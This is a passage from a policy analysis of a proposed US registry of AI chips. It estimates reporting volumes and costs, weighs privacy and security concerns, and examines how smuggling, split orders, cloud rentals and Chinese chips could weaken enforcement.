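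Sellers usually ship AI chips in bulk, so one report could list every serial number in a shipment. This would require far fewer reports than filing one for each chip.

| Average chips per report | Reports a year | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one common type of server) | 1.9 million | Somewhat more than the 1.4 million National Firearms Act applications in fiscal 2025 |
| 72 (one large rack) | 210,000 | About a third of the multiple handgun sales that dealers reported in 2021 |
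| 1,000 | 15,000 | Less than half the yearly notices on PEN Online |

The 72-chip estimate, about 570 reports a day, seems a reasonable middle case because Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of that size. Banks and other financial businesses filed an average of 12,870 suspicious activity reports a day in fiscal 2024, and more than four times as many cash reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

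These numbers are rough, because most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span about a factor of two and sales have probably risen since 2025. But the number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the computing power of Nvidia's shipments nearly doubled while the number of chips fell by about 15%. Even if the number of chips has doubled since then, a registry would receive far fewer reports than FinCEN does.

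The cost to companies would also be small compared with the price of the chips. If each report cost $100, which is more than any bank told GAO it spends on a cash report, the total would be $21 million a year in the middle case and about $190 million with one report per eight-chip server. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and related products was $111 billion in nine months of 2025. Even the higher cost would be about 0.1% of annual revenue at that rate.

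Chips can be compared fairly with guns only by number of records, because ATF's latest proposal gives no figure for what dealers spend on record-keeping (Everytown for Gun Safety, 2026). The $100 also leaves out the cost of investigating buyers, protecting the data and waiting for approval.

Correcting errors could cost more than the reports themselves. When Canadian officials checked guns at resale, they found wrong serial numbers for 3% of them. At that rate, 15 million chip transfers a year would add 450,000 wrong entries to the registry. If each took an hour to correct, BIS would need about 250 full-time staff for that alone. If companies copied serial numbers electronically and cut the error rate to 0.1%, eight or nine people could do it. BIS should therefore test the software with a few large sellers before making everyone use it.

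A registry limited to exports would be smaller. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If that share also applied to the number of chips from Nvidia and AMD, around 1.4 million of their 5 million would have gone abroad. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves out chips inside the United States. That saves work, but a smuggler can buy chips from an American seller and export them without telling anyone. BIS could at least ask designers to register every chip at manufacture, so that investigators could trace a chip found in China to its first buyer.

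### Company secrets

People object to gun registries largely because they list private individuals and the guns they keep at home. ATF says makers' and importers' records raise fewer concerns because they usually show a sale to a wholesaler or a shop and rarely name the final owner. Nearly all entries in a chip registry would likewise record sales between companies.

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A list of their chips would reveal very little about anyone's private life.

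Some privacy problems would remain. The other 29% includes smaller companies and universities. To find straw buyers, BIS would also need to know who controls each small company. This information is contentious in the United States, as the fight over FinCEN's ownership registry shows. A registry that also listed everyone who rents chips would raise much larger concerns, because it would show what a company's customers were doing.

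Commercial secrecy gives companies a stronger objection. An up-to-date list of chips would show how much computing power each AI developer had, when it was expanding and perhaps when it was preparing to train a new model. Competitors and investors would want this information. Outsiders can estimate the biggest companies' holdings from financial reports, but they don't have exact numbers by site and date.

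Distributors worry that if they had to report their customers to Nvidia, Nvidia could start selling to those customers directly. Distributors should therefore report to BIS, even though it would be simpler to let each designer keep a registry of its own chips.

Tracking also carries a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit a tracking feature to locate chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or even to disable them. The risk of disabling doesn't apply to a registry of serial numbers and owners, which doesn't need a way to control the chips. But a leak is still an argument against a registry, because a single database with the location of every large group of AI chips would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

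The June text of the Chip Security Act partly addresses this by applying the confidentiality rules in the main export control law and requiring Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. Huizenga's amendment also requires Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries that restrict sending data abroad. These provisions are sensible, but they don't limit how many officials could search the records or how long Commerce could keep them.

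BIS could reduce the risk by leaving the data with the companies and querying it by serial number, as ATF does with many large gun makers. That way, BIS could trace a chip found in China, but it couldn't add up a straw buyer's orders from several distributors or pick random chips to inspect. To do those things, BIS needs a central record of who holds which chips and at which site. The record doesn't need to include prices, contract terms or the purpose of each chip.

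BIS could also delete old entries much sooner than ATF can. Few AI chips stay in service for more than about six years, so BIS could delete an entry ten years after the last reported sale, or sooner if the owner proves it destroyed the chip. A short limit might make companies more willing to report. ATF makes a similar argument about background checks on private gun sales. It wants dealers to keep most of the forms for only 90 days so that privacy worries don't deter people from getting the checks.

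## How chips differ and which features would fail

A chip registry could borrow serial numbers, resale notices and random inspections from older rules on guns, precursor chemicals and cash. Some other features of those rules would fail because they rely on conditions that don't hold for chips, such as police regularly recovering the goods or an importing country wanting to keep them out.

### Seventeen companies

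Suppose sellers must report any buyer of 1,000 chips or more. Someone who wants 16,000 chips without a report needs 17 companies, each buying about 941, because 16 companies buying 999 each would get only 15,984. At $30,000 a chip, the order costs $480 million. Setting up 17 companies at $10,000 each would add $170,000, or about 0.04%.

Splitting cash deposits to avoid a report is a crime, and Congress could also criminalize splitting chip orders. But prosecutors would first have to find the 17 companies without a report from any seller.

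Tom's Hardware reported that a US draft rule would have given shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a simplified review. If BIS had treated each shipment separately, one company could have bought 16,000 chips in 16 shipments. If a company operated 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have had to negotiate with the United States. A company could have avoided that by putting 150,000 chips in each of two neighbouring countries. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

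The obvious fix is to add up all the purchases made for the same true owner. Officials would need records of purchases below the threshold to do this, so sellers would have to record every sale, as pharmacies do with cold medicine. The threshold would then only determine which totals officials look at.

With those records, officials would need to link only two of the 17 companies to the real buyer, since any two together bought about 1,880 chips. If officials had a 20% chance of linking each company, they would link at least two 88% of the time. This assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic. A competent lawyer would hide the buyer's ties to all 17 companies in the same way, so officials might well link none.

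The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a licence requirement for companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This works against a subsidiary that discloses its parent, but not against 17 Singaporean companies that each have a different Singaporean owner on paper.

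Even a well-known company's corporate structure can be hard to trace. When the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November 2026, it also had to list six affiliates, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Adding up chips by owner would therefore catch only careless buyers. It would be better to have sellers report every server, with no threshold, so that buyers couldn't avoid a report by keeping their purchases small. Cash reports need a threshold because banks would otherwise file an unmanageable number, but a chip registry without one might receive only about 210,000 reports a year.

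Officials could then also check each order against the buyer's electricity supply. A company needs about 2.6 megawatts to run 941 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and finding 17 sites with that much power is far harder than registering 17 companies.

### Nothing to trace

A gun trace begins with a gun that police have found, but diverted chips mostly end up in Chinese data centres, where US agents cannot seize them. Mexico sends serial numbers to ATF because it wants the gun smuggling to stop, whereas China has no such reason to help.

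Recoveries of diverted chips are not random. Customs officers in Malaysia might seize an entire batch, but officials cannot reach one in a guarded building in China. If recoveries were random, a low recovery rate would matter less, because smugglers move chips in large batches and one chip could expose a whole batch. Officials who recovered one in every 1,000 diverted chips at random would find at least one from a batch of 400 about 33% of the time, and from a batch of 4,000 about 98% of the time. BIS should still be able to trace any chip it finds, but it cannot expect recoveries to reveal patterns the way they do for ATF when many recently sold guns lead back to one shop.

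The best replacement is to start from missing chips instead of recovered ones. If BIS combined a registry with location checks, as IAPS recommends, officials could look up the last recorded holder of any chip that stopped responding to the checks and ask that holder where it is.

A chip that stops responding gives investigators less information than a gun trace, because it may be broken, in storage or diverted to Shenzhen. But investigators could get that information within days of the diversion, whereas police usually recover a gun years after its sale.

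Warranty returns may also expose a few diverted chips, because an owner cannot send a failed chip back to Nvidia without revealing its serial number. Large buyers can probably avoid this by keeping spares or paying a local workshop for repairs.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

Drug producers evade the UN's lists by switching to unlisted chemicals, and a list that restricted chips by name would have the same weakness. BIS set limits on performance instead, but Nvidia still designed chips that complied.

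| BIS rule | What the limits measured | Nvidia chip that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance, and the speed of exchanging data with other chips | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance, or performance for the size of the chip | H20 |
| January 2026, for case-by-case review | Processing performance and memory speed | H200 |

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded both its limits. Nvidia's A800 and H800 fell outside it because they exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS removed the data-exchange test and added a limit on "performance density", which officials said would cover both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily.

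Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead. For example, a chip with a performance score of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5. If the designer cuts it in half, each half scores 2,000 and has an area of 400 square millimetres, so the density is still 5.

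BIS chose the H200's export limits so that the chip would meet them. The limits are a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Loveless in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

Controlling chips by performance is better than listing them by name, even though companies can design around the limits. A chip that complies must be worse at something BIS measures, whereas a substitute chemical can make the same drug. The rule therefore achieves at least part of its purpose if BIS measures what matters, though BIS took a year to change its mind about whether to measure data exchange.

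Performance limits also go out of date, like the $10,000 cash threshold. If gaming processors double in performance every three years, a limit set at eight times their present level would start to cover them after nine years. BIS exempted consumer chips in 2023 but asked to be notified of exports of a few high-end gaming chips.

It also created a notice requirement for data centre chips just below the limits. An exporter must tell BIS before sending such chips to China, and the US government has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. A registry could likewise cover weaker data centre chips that need no licence. Nvidia had already been selling the A800 and H800 to China when BIS restricted them. With such a registry, BIS would at least have known who had bought them.

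BIS also has an advantage over drug regulators because the chip designers are known companies. Nvidia and AMD launch only a few data centre chips a year, so BIS could review each design before it went on sale.

### When the seller has doubts

Suspicion reports start many more tax investigations than cash reports do, but they would probably work less well for chip sellers than for banks. A chip seller can earn millions from one order, far more than a bank earns from one customer's deposits, so it has a stronger reason not to report a suspicious buyer.

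Suppose a $100 million order would bring the seller $50 million in profit, and reporting the buyer would lose the sale. The seller thinks there is a one in five chance that the buyer will divert the chips, and a one in four chance that officials would then find out and impose a fine, so the overall chance of a fine is 5%. A seller who cared only about money would stay quiet unless the fine was more than $1 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.05), or ten times the value of the order.

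Jensen Huang said Nvidia came to doubt Megaspeed after a site visit, when Megaspeed refused to open some boxed servers for inspection (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to Megaspeed. But investigators had already asked Nvidia for its sales records, so it is unclear whether Nvidia would have acted as quickly without that request.

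Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the date when Nvidia said it had cut the company off, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The totals in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* suggest that Megaspeed paid about $34,000 a chip on average, so $787 million would buy roughly 23,000 chips.

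Earlier orders or sales by other companies might explain these imports, and both Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing. But a seller's private blacklist does not bind every reseller. A government listing has more force, but Megaspeed's came only on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), 18 months after the request for records.

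The wording of a reporting duty also matters. Huang told senators that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, but said in his written statement that he did not believe it was. These statements can both be true, and if sellers had to report only diversion they believed was happening, Nvidia would have had nothing to file. Banks must file when they have reason to suspect a crime, and a rule for chip sellers would need at least the same standard.

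Requiring reports of specific events would be more reliable. Sellers could be required to tell BIS within two days if a buyer refuses an inspection, leaves servers in their boxes for months or changes the delivery address after paying. Staff would not have to judge the customer, and investigators could later check whether the event had happened. Smugglers would learn which events trigger a report, as they learned the $10,000 cash threshold, but they could avoid being reported for refusing an inspection only by allowing it.

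BIS could also put reporting duties on companies that profit less from the sale. A freight company that earns $50,000 for moving $100 million of servers has much less to lose than the seller by reporting a request for unmarked boxes. But it knows less about the buyer, so its reports would supplement the seller's.

A critic of location tracking argues in Tech Policy Press that it would burden responsible companies and do little to stop smugglers. He prefers better customer vetting and closer oversight of resellers. But vetting would burden the same companies, and it depends more on their willingness to lose a sale.

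### Governments that want the chips

Pre-export notification worked in Kenya because Kenyan officials were willing to stop a suspicious shipment of pseudoephedrine. Notifying Beijing of an AI chip shipment would not help in the same way.

Beijing blocks some chips, seemingly to manage its own industry. It is holding up the H200s stored in Hong Kong, though several major Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing could release the held chips at any time.

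The more useful notices would go to countries on the smuggling routes. More than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Notifying India could have helped if an official had asked why a drug company needed so many AI chips and had been willing to stop the sale.

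Countries such as Malaysia may dislike being linked to smuggling, but they also want investment in data centres. Requiring their governments to approve orders in writing would not solve this, because a government that wants the chips can approve every order.

The United States can reward governments that cooperate. For example, BIS could drop the extra licence requirements for Malaysia once Malaysian officials answer notices promptly and admit inspectors who arrive unannounced. This should work as long as Malaysia values access to American chips more than the suspicious trade. BIS would still need its own inspections, since a government could answer every notice without checking anything.

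### Renting instead of owning

A criminal has to hold a gun to use it, but a chip's user can be in another country and not appear in any record of who owns the chip.

If cloud companies had to report their largest customers, a customer could avoid being reported by splitting its rentals among several companies, just as a buyer can split purchases. Running a finished model on 999 chips from each of 17 cloud companies would be easy, because each group of chips can answer different users' questions. Training one large model this way would be harder, because the chips must constantly exchange data, and slow links between sites waste computing power.

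Customer reports would therefore work better for large training runs than for everyday use of AI. Someone could open 17 accounts with the same cloud company to keep the chips close together, but the company could then see large amounts of data passing between supposedly unrelated customers. It would have to look for this traffic, and it has the same commercial reason not to look as a chip seller does.

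### Three to six years

Some differences make chips easier to track. People can make guns at home, but not advanced AI chips. The chips are also expensive enough to justify checking individual buyers, and a large cluster of chips needs a building with a substantial power supply.

AI chips also have a short life, typically three to six years, which would help a registry cover most chips in use. If a registry of new chips opened at the end of 2027, most unregistered chips would be out of use sometime between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

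Delays in legislation also matter more when chips have short lives. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Newsroom America. If the act became law at the end of 2026, the first security mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The table shows how much of a chip's life would be over by each date if it entered service at the end of May 2025.

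| Working life of the chip | Over by the end of 2027 | Over by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | All |
| 4 years | 65% | All |
| 6 years | 43% | 93% |

Chips bought when the bill appeared could therefore perform most of their lifetime computing before any mechanism became compulsory. A model trained on them would still be useful to its owner after the chips were scrapped.

Smuggled chips may also stay in use longer than average. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024 and has since released much more powerful chips, yet H200s were still valuable enough in late 2026 for hundreds of thousands to be waiting in Hong Kong. A company that can't easily buy the latest chips to replace its old ones will probably keep using them until they break, so lifespan estimates based on American data centres may be too short for China.

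Buyers can also stock up before a rule takes effect. In 2023 some companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that they needed more time to prepare for new controls. BIS replied that a six-month delay to its 2022 rule would have let Chinese users stockpile parts for supercomputers. The Chip Security Act could give buyers a year to stock up.

Stockpiling chips costs more than stockpiling guns because chips lose value in storage. If an H200 has a useful life of four years, six months in storage wastes an eighth of it. Storing the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong for that long would waste the equivalent of 75,000 chips' entire useful lives. But a buyer could instead install the chips immediately and never register them.

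BIS could reduce this gap by collecting serial numbers and first buyers straight away, before it decides how to check locations.

### Chips that no American company sells

A registry that relies on American sellers would contain no Chinese chips. This is a small problem for export enforcement, because BIS is looking for American chips, but a much larger one for anyone who wants to know which companies or countries could train the most capable models.

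Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data, and Huawei has an interest in making the claim. But it is plausible, since US rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and Beijing has limited imports of the others.

Huawei was also exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026) and considering Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027. Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products, so a buyer who chooses it to avoid the American tracking registry gives up performance, though less as the gap narrows.

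After the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed an early version of this concern on to BIS. A constituent had warned that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS said it shared the concern about rules that put American companies at a disadvantage.

Selling China more American chips may not keep Chinese buyers from switching to Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in February 2026 that allowing H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI industry. If so, relaxing the tracking rules would do little to keep Chinese buyers either. Buyers in Malaysia or Brazil might respond more to looser rules, because they don't have the same political reasons to prefer Huawei.

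Chinese chips could also weaken the checks on American ones. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 Nvidia chips, sends them to China and fills its data centre with Huawei chips instead. The data centre's electricity use would look normal. An inspector would have to verify the chips' electronic signatures to notice the substitution, though location checks should show that the Nvidia chips were no longer responding. Fitting out a data centre with Huawei chips is far more expensive than filling a warehouse with dummy servers, but the Huawei chips would bring in revenue, unlike the dummies.

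BIS could learn about some Chinese designs by requiring foundries outside China to report Chinese orders. Its 2023 rules gave foundries new warning signs for recognising restricted designs and required a licence to make chips for certain Chinese companies. A reporting duty would not cover chips made in Chinese factories.

To cover those, China would have to keep its own registry and let others check it. Beijing has no reason to do this to help enforce American export controls. It might agree under a treaty that also let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. But neither the June text of the Chip Security Act nor BIS's current rules would give BIS a record of the chips inside the United States.
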